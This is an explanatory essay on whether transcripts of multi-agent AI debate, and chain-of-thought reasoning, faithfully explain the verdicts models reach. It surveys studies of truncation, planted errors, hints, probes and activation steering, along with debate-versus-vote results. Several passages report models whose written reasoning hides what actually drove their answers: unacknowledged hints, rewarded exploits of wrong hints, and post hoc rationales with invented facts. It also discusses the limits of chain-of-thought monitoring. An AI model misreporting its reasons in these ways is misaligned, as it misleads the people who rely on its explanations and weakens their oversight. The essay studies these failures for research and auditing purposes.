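# Do transcripts of deliberation between AI agents explain the decision they reach?

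## What is a deliberation transcript, and when does it explain a verdict?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. An AI agent is such a model given a task and its own set of instructions. Developers often give several agents the same question. The agents answer separately, read one another's answers and answer again, and the group then gives a final answer, called the verdict. Researchers call this process multi-agent debate, although many of these debates are more like committee meetings than contests. The transcript is the software's log of everything the agents wrote to one another before the verdict.

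People who have to explain automated decisions like transcripts because they record claims, objections and changes of mind in ordinary language, whereas few people can interpret the arithmetic inside a language model. But a transcript can mislead in the same way as the minutes of a meeting. A committee may settle a matter on grounds that nobody mentions, then record a respectable reason instead. Whether a transcript explains a verdict depends on what caused the verdict, and how well the transcript is written is weak evidence of that.

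### How a debate runs

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) gave the procedure its standard form. Each agent first answers alone. The software then adds the other agents' answers and reasoning to each agent's prompt, along with the request "can you give an updated response", and each agent writes a new answer. This cycle can repeat for any number of rounds. Du and colleagues mostly ran three copies of a ChatGPT model for two rounds. On arithmetic problems, the debating agents got 81.8% right, compared with 67.0% for a single agent and 69.0% for a majority vote among agents that answered independently.

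One of their examples concerns a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. Agent 1 calculates a total of 225 gems after some muddled algebra, while Agent 2 correctly answers 595. After reading Agent 2's working, Agent 1 accepts that there are 140 rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. A round later it answers 595 and writes that it agrees with Agent 2. This may be a case of one agent correcting another, but Agent 1's last message never mentions the emeralds it had miscounted, so we can't tell from the message whether it found its error or copied the answer.

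*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) defines the procedure more exactly. In each round, an agent receives the question and the previous round's answers, both its own and those of the other agents. After round t, a voting rule V turns the individual answers into a group answer, yₜ = V(answers after round t). Applying V to the first answers gives y₀, the verdict the group would have reached without discussion.

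*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) groups the ways agents can reach a decision into voting, consensus and a judge. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) describes variants of the first two. Under consensus, the agents work towards one shared solution until more than half of them, more than 66%, or all of them agree. In a vote, each agent may cast a single ballot, rank the candidates, approve as many as it likes, or spread 25 points over them. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents solve puzzles about which players tell the truth. If no majority emerges, a supervisor agent reads the complete debate history and decides. Its prompt requires comprehensive reasoning and limits the explanation to 100 words.

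Designers also choose who speaks when. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. In one arrangement, the models answered at the same time and then saw each other's verdicts. In the other, they took turns, so later speakers had already read the earlier verdicts. Each debate stopped at consensus or after four rounds. In the turn-taking debates, speaking order strongly shaped the verdicts of two of the three models.

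Such panels have spread well beyond arithmetic. Choi and colleagues included professional medicine in their test questions. According to *From Diagnosis to Redesign* (2026), Park and Seo built a debating chatbot that assesses students' critical thinking. *L-MAD* (2026) applies debate to legal reasoning, *Aetheria* (2025) applies it to judging whether online content is safe, and *MASCA* (2025) proposes a multi-agent system for credit assessment.

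### A loan panel

In an invented case of that last kind, a self-employed decorator asks a lender for £15,000 to buy a van. Her file shows monthly earnings that range from £900 to £4,200 and average about £2,600, and one missed card payment two years ago. The monthly repayment would be £330. Three copies of one model, agents A, B and C, judge the application.

Working alone, A refuses because the income is unstable, B refuses because of the missed payment, and C approves because average earnings cover the repayment almost eight times over. The panel starts 2 to 1 for refusal. In the first round of discussion, A repeats its point. B still refuses, but now cites unstable income instead of the missed payment. C still approves, but concedes that the earnings are uneven. In the second round, C switches to refusal, writing that after considering the other assessments it finds the income too unstable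 for a fixed repayment. The panel refuses unanimously, citing unstable income.

Suppose the decorator asks why, and the lender sends her the transcript. The lender could be making any of three claims. The claim of influence is that the messages changed the verdict. The claim about stated reasons is that the agents were moved by what they wrote about income. The claim of completeness is that the log leaves out nothing decisive. Each of these can be true while another is false, though people often conflate them.

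The discussion's influence on the verdict depends on the decision rule. If the panel decides by majority, its first answers already amounted to a refusal, so y₀ and y₂ are the same and the discussion seems to have changed only C's answer. If the lender requires unanimity, the first answers gave no verdict, and the discussion may have produced one. The transcript could be identical in both cases because the rule is set in the software.

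Now suppose the lender requires unanimity, and C switched because two peers outnumbered it. Two refusals without reasons would also have changed its decision. The claim about influence holds, because C would have kept approving without the messages, but the claim about stated reasons fails, because the unstable income C cited made no difference to its decision.

Conversely, the stated reason can be true of every agent even if the messages had no effect on the verdict. Unstable income may have influenced all three agents, even B, whose first answer happened to mention the missed payment first. And C might have noticed the problem on a second look at the file, without seeing the other agents' messages.

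Completeness fails most easily when the transcript omits the agents' instructions. Suppose the lender instructs every agent, in the prompt, to prefer refusal in borderline cases. C read A's argument about income, was persuaded by it, and reported this accurately. Without that instruction, C would still have approved after reading the same argument. Influence and stated reasons both hold, but the decorator doesn't learn that the refusal depended on the instruction, which is what she would most like to know.

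Completeness can also hold when the other two fail. Suppose the panel again decides by majority rule, and A and B would have refused with or without a discussion, A because of income and B because of the missed payment. Their first answers settled the case, and both are in the log, so a patient reader could find everything that decided it. But the reason the panel finally agreed on would still misrepresent the decision, because B's vote was not based on income.

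Real systems leave such gaps by design. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), each debater is prompted to defend an assigned answer by writing "private reasoning" and then an argument, but the judge sees only the argument. Because the answer is assigned, the debater would have had to find reasons for whichever one it was given. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had each agent write a reply, a label for how much it agreed, its current choice and its position, but passed only the reply to the other agents. Transcripts can also be thin because the agents write little. In one legal example in *L-MAD*, Agent 1 points to an exception clause, and Agents 2 and 3 each say only "Agree".

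### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of explanations that people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case, because the judge acts on it.

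They also argue that human readers cannot test for faithfulness by rating explanations, since such ratings measure plausibility. Showing that explanations help users is also weak evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlighting had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. They say that claims that a system explains itself by design need to be verified too. They think perfect faithfulness is unattainable and propose treating it as a matter of degree, which may vary by model, task and individual case. A transcript could then explain a panel's arithmetic fairly well but its loan decisions poorly.

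Chun, Elkins and Lee (2026), in *AgenticSimLaw*, apply the distinction directly to transcripts. Their system stages a small seven-turn trial in which a prosecutor agent and a defence agent argue over whether a young offender will be arrested again within three years, and a judge agent decides. The log includes more than most do, such as the agents' private strategies and three updates of the judge's provisional view. Chun and colleagues present these logs as a form of explainable AI, but advise readers to treat them as plausible explanations because the agents' reported confidence did not track their accuracy. This caution is sensible, but it concerns whether the verdicts are right. An agent can reach a wrong verdict and still give a faithful account of how it did so. Chun and colleagues also hope that auditors will learn from the logs which facts influenced the outcome, which would require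 the logs to be faithful.

Unfaithful reasons may still be good reasons. A causal explanation identifies what caused a decision, while a justification gives reasons that support it, whether or not they caused it. Philosophers make the same distinction for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour. That reason is just as strong if the minister is corrupt and introduces the tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. The encyclopedia adds that some reasons explain an action without favouring it or motivating anyone. If C switched because it was outnumbered, the head count explains the switch but offers little support for refusing, since A and B are copies of C. The lender may still find a good justification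 useful. But if the decorator plans to steady her income and apply again, she needs to know whether her income caused the refusal.

### Finding the cause

A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing its needle down by hand doesn't bring rain, because low air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this example to introduce the idea that causes are things we can use to change their effects. Sentences about unstable income could be related to refusals in the same way. The model could lean towards refusal when it reads the file, and that lean could produce both the sentences and the vote. Finding these sentences alongside refusals, even in a thousand transcripts, could not rule this out.

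An intervention can do this by changing one thing on purpose, holding the rest fixed, and observing what follows. Philosophers call the ideal intervention surgical, meaning that any later change should come about only through the thing altered. A drug trial without a placebo breaks this rule, since patients may recover because they were given a pill, regardless of what was in it. Deleting A's whole message from the loan discussion also breaks it, because the deletion removes both an argument about income and one of the two votes for refusal. If C then continues to approve the loan, either loss could be the reason. Replacing only the sentences about income is closer to a surgical intervention.

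An intervention tests a counterfactual, which is what would have happened if something had been different. Nobody can run this test on a human committee, because the meeting happens only once. Software can restore a panel of language models to the same point and rerun it many times with one message altered. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single rerun that ends in approval shows little. The useful comparison is between the rates of refusal across many runs with and without the change.

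Researchers first need to compare the debate with a no-peer control, in which the same agents reconsider for as many rounds without seeing any peer's response. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) do this by giving each agent the usual message for the round with the other agents' responses removed. This control matters because models often change their answers just because they are asked again. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions on which five copies of GPT-4o had disagreed and asked each copy to reconsider alone. The copies changed their answers 37% of the time.

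Comparing the group's answer before the discussion (y₀) with its answer afterward (yₜ) can mislead in both directions. C might have switched to refusal even without hearing from A and B. Or A or B might have changed its answer without the discussion, and the messages might have prevented that. The verdict would then depend on the discussion even though it stayed the same.

### Two opposed intuitions

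People come to transcripts with strong expectations, and there are good grounds for each of the two common ones.

A transcript contains every message through which the agents could have influenced one another, but it doesn't show which messages had an effect, or why. When C writes its second answer, A's and B's messages are in its prompt, and the three copies have no other channel between them. Members of a human committee, by contrast, also exchange glances and talk in the corridor. Because the agents interact only through text, *Aetheria* concludes that the debate "serves as a natural, human-readable explanation". But a model can read a message and still answer as it would have done without it. And when a message does have an effect, the cause may be the word "refuse" at the end rather than the argument before it.

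Others point out that these models can easily write a good case for or against the loan. Researchers sometimes ask for such text deliberately. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) studies a technique in which the model is given a question and its answer, then writes a chain of reasoning that leads to that answer. Models also seem to do something similar unasked. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports patterns which suggest that leading models often lean towards an answer because of how a question is framed, then build reasoning to support it. A reason composed after the decision and presented as its cause is called a post hoc rationale. Reasoning can be a post hoc rationale even if it appears before the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues,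 2023) examines the reasoning that a single model writes before answering and observes that "this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one". Still, a model's ability to write such rationales doesn't prove that any given reason is one.

The two intuitions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different pieces of text. Batra and colleagues distinguish the reasoning an agent reads from the reasoning it writes. A's argument about income might have changed C's decision, while C's own paragraph about income, written a moment later, had no effect on it. In that case, C would still refuse the loan if its own paragraph were deleted, but would approve it if A's argument were replaced.

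## How can one test whether stated reasoning drove an answer?

Researchers can test whether stated reasoning drove an answer by editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. The strengths and weaknesses of this method are easiest to see with one model working alone, because its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, is a single text, and no other agents can persuade or outnumber it. Researchers have since extended the method to debates, where they force early answers and alter the messages that agents send one another.

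### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

Lanham and colleagues tried four such edits in 2023 on a language model with 175 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. They gave it eight multiple-choice tests and collected 100 chains of thought for each question, most three to six sentences long. In one question, 30% of an invented people, the Huhulians, own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model has to work out what share of all Huhulians own at least four. It multiplies 0.3 by 0.24, gets 7.2% and picks option D.

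In one test, the researchers cut off the chain of thought after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on, each time asking the model to answer immediately. If the model already picks D before it has multiplied anything, the multiplication probably made no difference to its choice. If it picks something else, the missing sentences mattered. The chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra questions like this one, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

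Planting a mistake in the reasoning also tests whether the answer depends on it. A second model rewrites one sentence so that it is wrong, and the first model continues from there. When the second model changed the 24% to 20%, the first calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and switched its answer from 7.2% to 4.67%, so it was evidently using its own working. The eight tasks ranked in almost the same order on this test as they did with cutting.

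Stated reasoning could also affect an answer through something other than its meaning. A longer text gives the model more computation before it answers, so Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to test whether length alone helped. Accuracy did not rise. The exact wording might also carry information that human readers can't see, so they had another model paraphrase the reasoning without seeing the question. Accuracy barely changed, which is reassuring because it suggests that the answers did not depend on information hidden in the phrasing.

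Accuracy gains were a poor guide to whether the model used its reasoning. On questions from a Chinese civil service logic exam, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet the answers depended on that reasoning more than they did in any other task except algebra. Model size also mattered, with a 13-billion-parameter model changing its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one on seven of the eight tasks, presumably because the larger model could more often answer without help.

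None of these tests shows directly whether the text describes the model's computation. A reason given after the fact can still be true. For example, someone may know at once that seven times eight is 56, and then correctly explain that they remember it from school. Lanham and colleagues also accept that reasoning produced after the answer can be faithful, and claim only that reasoning which affects the answer has fewer ways of being unfaithful.

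### Planting a hint

Researchers can also add something to the question instead of altering the reasoning. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) was an early demonstration. As Lanham and colleagues describe it, the prompt included worked examples that nudged the model towards a particular answer. The model gave that answer, but its chain of thought contained other reasons and no mention of the examples.

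Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) summarises a study by Chen and colleagues of reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. The researchers added a hint to some questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. Once they had confirmed that a hint influenced the answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out for brevity.

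Chen and colleagues then trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing the wrong answers the hints pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the settings their written reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. In Anthropic's example, a medical question about what raises the risk of cancer comes with a hint that points to fish. The model argues at length for fish and doesn't mention the hint.

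Newer figures look better. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) collected 10,506 cases in which one of 12 reasoning models followed a misleading hint. The model failed to acknowledge the hint anywhere in only 11.8% of them. But these models write their reasoning separately from the answer they show the user, and more than half the time the answer didn't mention the hint. This matters for debates because designers often pass on an agent's reply without its reasoning.

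The gap between Young's figures and Anthropic's is not good evidence of progress, because the models, hints and scoring methods differ. The scoring method matters a good deal. In *Lie to Me* (2026), two automatic methods of deciding whether a model had acknowledged a hint gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. There is some evidence that training a model to reason helps, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such hints significantly more often than other models.

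An account that omits a hint that influenced the answer is incomplete, but the reasons it does give may still have influenced the answer too, as in the loan case with the unlogged instruction to prefer refusal. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tests for this by taking chains that don't mention the hint, replacing each with three dots, and counting the chain as faithful if the answer changes. A chain can fail the hint test and pass this one, because the hint test looks for a missing cause, while this one checks whether the written text affected the answer.

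### Reading the answer before the reasoning

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) examined the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", before the model had written any reasoning. They tested five small models on four kinds of questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

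For each kind of question, the researchers averaged the activations that came before a "yes" and subtracted the average of those that came before a "no". This gave them a direction pointing toward "yes", which they could use as a detector, called a probe. On new questions, the probe scored a "yes" case above a "no" case more than 90% of the time in most pairings of model and task, compared with 50% for guessing. It did worst on logical deduction, at 69% to 88%. The models also gained most from writing out their reasoning on these questions, which suggests that they worked out more of the answer as they wrote.

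A probe may predict an answer from activations that don't cause it, so Cox and colleagues pushed the model's activations along the "yes" or "no" direction while it wrote. The answer often flipped, and in every case these pushes were more effective than equally large ones in unrelated directions. In some of the new chains of thought, the model invented facts to suit the new answer, writing in one that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that the pushes continued until the model had given its answer, so they may have acted partly on the choice of the last word.

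Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At successive points in each chain, they tried to predict the final answer with a probe, by forcing the model to answer, and by asking another model to read the text so far. On exam questions that mostly need recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, long before the other model could predict the answer from the text. The answer was in effect settled while the text still presented it as undecided. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, although predictions from the text still lagged somewhat for GPT-OSS.

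Even small models do not always decide before they reason. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had a model decide whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. Before the model reasoned, their probe ranked a "speak" case above a "silent" one 66% of the time, barely better than the 63% that a predictor achieved from the conversation text alone. After the model reasoned, the probe's figure was 98%. The comparison with a text-only predictor is worth copying, because an answer may be easy to guess from the question even if the model has not settled on it. Later reasoning might also overturn a real early leaning.

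### Project Ariadne

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) describes the editing tests using causal graphs. The question q, the reasoning steps s₁ to sₙ and the answer a are points on the graph, with arrows from causes to effects. Each step depends on the question and all earlier steps, and the answer depends on the question and all the steps. One arrow therefore runs directly from q to a, and if a model relies only on that arrow, the steps don't affect its answer.

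The notation do(sₖ = s′ₖ) means that the investigator replaces step k with s′ₖ, whatever the model would have written there. The model then writes the remaining steps afresh and gives a new answer, a′. The sensitivity of the answer to the edit is

φ = 1 − S(a, a′)

where S scores the similarity of the two answers from 0 to 1. In the treasure-chest problem, a step might state that there are 140 rubies. If the investigator changes this to 150, a model that follows the edit will count 300 emeralds and 625 gems. If it still answers 595, S is 1 and φ is 0. Khanzadeh counts a violation of faithfulness when the edit was a substantial contradiction but the similarity still exceeds a set threshold.

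In the experiment, an agent built on GPT-4o answered the questions. Khanzadeh then reversed the first step of its reasoning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored how similar the new answers were to the originals. An answer that stayed much the same despite the reversal counted as a violation. The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. In one case, the edited reasoning began by denying that humans cause climate change, yet the final answer had a similarity score of 0.97. Khanzadeh concludes that outside mathematics the reasoning is largely for show, and that what the model learned in training decides the answer.

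It is unclear how much data these percentages are based on. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 queries but later refers to an audit of 30 traces. Thirty traces are too few to produce the reported rates, because a rate that rounds to 96% needs at least 23 traces (22 violations out of 23) and one that rounds to 92% needs at least 12 (11 out of 12), which makes 35 before counting any in mathematics. Yet the overall rate of 0.767 matches 23 violations out of 30. Khanzadeh also reports no reruns without an edit, so some of the sensitivity in mathematics could be ordinary variation between runs. The contrast between mathematics and the other subjects is more believable than any single figure, because it fits what Lanham and colleagues found with algebra and school science.

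### When the answer stays the same

Even with better numbers, a high violation rate wouldn't establish that the written reasoning had no effect on the answer. Khanzadeh reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and went back to its usual answer. If it wrote, for example, that the first step must be mistaken because the evidence points to human emissions, that written correction may well have produced the answer. The formula would still give this model a φ of 0, the same as a model whose answer didn't depend on the text at all.

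Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, distinguish three outcomes after a planted error. The model may continue correctly without comment, correct the error openly, or follow it to a wrong answer. They planted more than 21,000 errors in the reasoning of Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google. It followed 3.9% of them on school mathematics, 22.3% on general exam questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Human annotators reread a random sample and put the last figure at 24%, compared with 44% from automatic scoring of the same sample, but the order of the tasks stayed the same.

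The kind of error mattered much less than the difficulty of the task. Wrong numbers misled Gemma in 3.9% of cases in school mathematics and 64.5% of cases in long arithmetic problems. Errors early in a chain also did more damage than later ones.

Telling silent recovery from open correction is harder. Jia and Mu had another model label each case, and changing that model's instructions changed the share of silent recoveries from 4% to 89% of the cases in which Gemma hadn't followed the error. Two human annotators did better, agreeing on 97% of a sample, and they judged that the original labels had counted too many open corrections. An investigator who reports only that the answer stayed the same loses this distinction, and one who relies on a model to make it needs to check the labels by hand.

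A silent recovery is better evidence that the text did not affect the answer, but it is also limited, because the model may treat the incorrect step inserted by the test differently from the correct step it replaced. An accountant who recalculates an obviously wrong figure from the receipts may still rely on the figures that look right. A version of DeepSeek-R1 that had learned in training to check its own work followed only 2.7% to 16.8% of the errors, depending on the task. By Khanzadeh's measure, such checking would make a model look less faithful.

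### When the answer changes

A changed answer shows that the edit had some effect, but not that the model's original reasoning drove its original answer. The edited text is no longer the model's own reasoning, and the model may simply follow whatever text it is given. Cox and colleagues found that models deferred to a false argument even when they hadn't needed an argument to reach their answers. When they replaced the reasoning with dots, the answer changed at most 20% of the time in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task. But when they altered the reasoning to imply the opposite answer, every model flipped more than half of its answers on questions about historical anachronisms, where reasoning had helped accuracy least.

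One way around this is to change the model's activations and leave the visible text alone. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave a small model puzzles about made-up names. Each puzzle took two to six steps, and the model had to look up one fact to find the next. For each step, they also ran a version in which that step led to a different name. They then copied the activations for the different name into the original run, at the place where the model had written the step. If the model used what it had written, it should reach a particular new answer that the researchers knew in advance.

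With copying, the model reached the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 88.2% when Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane edited the written name instead. They conclude that text editing exaggerates how much the model relies on its own steps, most of all on the shortest puzzles, where the gap was 20 points. Part of the gap may come from the copying itself, because even when they copied in a change to the underlying fact, the answer changed only 83% of the time. Either way, most of the steps affected the answer.

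Cutting text out can mislead in a similar way, because it can make the content seem to matter more than it did. In Mendi and Bent's experiment, cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Much of the effect came from breaking the usual format, which pushed the model towards the way it behaves without reasoning, when it chose to speak on almost every occasion. The first half of the real reasoning did pull decisions back towards the original ones, so the content had a modest influence.

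### Reasons that cover for each other

Suppose an agent would refuse the decorator's loan for either unstable income or the missed payment alone. If an investigator deletes only the sentence about income, the agent still refuses because of the payment, and vice versa. Each reason therefore has a φ of 0, and an investigator who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither mattered, even though deleting both would turn the refusal into an approval.

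Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested whether models use the evidence they cite. They asked six models 150 questions from medical exams and had each model name the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then removed the concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. In one question, a newborn had a cleft palate, a small jaw and a heart defect. Removing the facial features didn't change the model's answer, but removing the heart defect did, so Bolla and colleagues classed the facial features as cited but unused. This is open to the objection that the facial features were backup evidence, which would have settled the case had the heart defect been less clear.

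Bolla and colleagues also found that removals changed correct answers 21% of the time and incorrect ones 40% of the time. They suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards. Redundancy would produce the same pattern, since a straightforward case usually contains several signs that point to the same answer. Separating the two explanations would require removing concepts in combination. Five concepts make 31 possible combinations, few enough to test with software.

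### Tasks too long to do without writing

The best argument for trusting written reasoning is that some tasks can't be done without it. Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed number of layers to produce each new piece. This limits how many operations they can do one after another. Following a ball under shuffled cups, for example, requires taking the swaps in order, and if there are enough swaps, a transformer that has to answer immediately runs out of layers. If it writes down the ball's position after each swap, it can read that note and use all its layers again for the next swap.

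*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) models a transformer with fixed depth and fixed numerical precision. Without written steps, such a transformer can solve only the narrow class of problems that shallow circuits can solve in parallel. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T elementary logical operations can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) found that a chain adds little to what a transformer can solve if it grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length, but considerably more if it grows in proportion to the length.

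On such a task, at least some of the written steps must contribute to the answer, because the model can't reach it without them. This broadly fits the experiments, in which Gemma followed planted errors most often on hard problems and DeepSeek-R1's answer became readable only gradually on graduate-level science. Anthropic concedes that the questions in the hint study weren't hard enough to require written reasoning. The argument doesn't cover decisions a model can make without writing anything, such as picking "approve" or "refuse" for a one-page loan file. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that fewer tasks would need written steps as models learned to do more internally, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that recent leading models' gains without written reasoning already cast doubt on the future of monitoring it.

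Necessary reasoning can also leave out things that influenced the answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave models a difficult medical diagnosis task. For cases in which a model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without written reasoning, they compared its accuracy with and without one fact about the patient. If the model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't, then at least a fifth of its correct answers, (50 − 40)/50, depend partly on that fact.

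By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and the reasoning almost never mentioned it. Bürger and colleagues explain that a model may need written steps for one part of a problem, such as converting laboratory values into familiar units, while another fact affects the answer without being used in those steps. They expect reasoning to be more informative when a model has to work on a fact at length, but they haven't tested this. Their method gives a rate across many answers, so it can't show whether sex affected a particular patient's diagnosis.

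## How much of the verdict is settled before the agents talk?

Editing tests need access to the model and many reruns. A reader who has only the transcript can start by comparing the verdict with the answers the agents gave before reading one another's. If a majority vote on those first answers (y₀) already gives the verdict, the discussion may not have affected it. Researchers have made this comparison over thousands of questions, and the first vote usually does about as well as the debate. These results are averages, so they don't show how the discussion affected any one verdict.

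### The first vote against the debate

Choi and colleagues gave seven sets of questions to panels of five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. The sets ranged from arithmetic and professional medicine to choosing the more helpful or less harmful of two chatbot conversations. A single agent got 72.1% right on average, and a majority vote on the five first answers got 76.9%. The best of nine debate settings got 73.8%, with every agent reading all the others' responses for two rounds. The order was the same for panels of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, with 62.0% for a single agent, 72.4% for the vote and 69.9% for the best debate.

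The Qwen average depends heavily on 100 arithmetic questions, on which the vote got 99% right and the debate 76%. Without them, the vote scored 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. After debating, three copies of GPT-4 also scored within two points of their own first vote on each of four question sets. It is fairer to conclude that debate added little than that it did harm.

Du and colleagues had found the opposite, with debate beating a majority vote on arithmetic by almost 13 points. Some of the disagreement may come from the software that extracts the final answer from each agent's text. Choi and colleagues scored school mathematics problems in two ways. With Du and colleagues' extraction method, debate got 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. When each agent had to put its final answer in a fixed format, debate got 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. Debate's apparent advantage in reasoning may therefore have come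 partly from tidier formatting.

### Why talk can leave the average where it was

To explain their results, Choi and colleagues use a model in which agents only count answers. Each agent keeps a weight for every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. When it reads a peer's answer, it adds one to that answer's weight.

Suppose an agent's weights are 2 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one, so that it answers correctly two times in three. It reads the answer of one peer with the same weights. If the peer is right, the agent's weights become 3 and 1, and its belief in the right answer rises to 3/4. If the peer is wrong, the weights become 2 and 2, and its belief falls to 1/2. The peer is right two times in three, so the expected belief is

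(2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3

which is where the agent started. The same holds in every later round. Mathematicians call a quantity like this, whose expected next value always equals its present one, a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is the usual example.

Voting does improve accuracy in this model. If five such agents answer independently, the majority is right 79% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least three agents are wrong at once. If all five then read all five answers and vote again, each agent is still right 67% of the time on average, but the new majority is right only 76% of the time. The agents have updated on the same five answers, so they tend to make the same mistakes. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this loss. N agents whose answers have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to only N/(1 +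 (N − 1)ρ) independent agents, so five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7.

The martingale result requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, itself included. This is true of identical agents that all read one another, but it can fail if the agents start with different beliefs or if each reads only some of the others. The model also gives every peer's answer the same weight, however good the argument for it, so the result can't show that real agents ignore arguments. At most, it shows that the accuracy of real panels looks much as it would if the agents did ignore them.

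Even that likeness is imperfect. Individual agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round on most of the question sets, as the model predicts, but on formal logic the Qwen agents fell from 49.4% in the first round of debate to 40.5% in the fifth. On arithmetic, most of the loss seems to have occurred by the first round, since a Qwen agent working alone got 81.4% right and the agents in that round averaged 54.0%. A graph that starts at the first round looks flat because it leaves out this earlier drop.

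### When debate gains

Choi and colleagues also tried requiring any agent that reached the right answer to keep it. No real panel could follow this rule, because it requires knowing the right answer. In five-round debates on formal logic, it raised accuracy from 50.0% to 68.3%. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, but the result suggests that agents in ordinary debates often reach a right answer and then abandon it.

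Debate can therefore help if something favours right answers over wrong ones. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, propose using confidence for this. In the counting example, suppose right answers come with more confidence, so a right answer adds 2 to the weight and a wrong one still adds 1. The expected belief is then (2/3 × 4/5) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 0.70, up from 0.67 at the start. This works only if confident agents are right more often. Language models are often confident when wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to report confidence accurately and to take account of their peers' confidence.

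They also made the first answers more varied, by sampling ten and choosing five that included as many different answers as possible. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of debates in which at least one agent began with the right answer from 79% to 91%. With both changes, debate scored 61.9% on formal logic, compared with 54.8% for a majority vote, and 36.1% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 33.5%. The comparison probably overstates debate's advantage, because the vote used five sampled answers instead of ten and apparently came from the untrained model.

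Liu and colleagues also extend the counting model to include the agent's own judgement of what it reads. After criticising its peers' solutions, each agent also adds weight to the answers it favours. Accuracy rises if this criticism supports the right answer more strongly than the agent's existing belief does, although the gains shrink with each round. Liu and colleagues report that training models on pairs of conflicting solutions the models had produced themselves improved later debates on mathematics problems.

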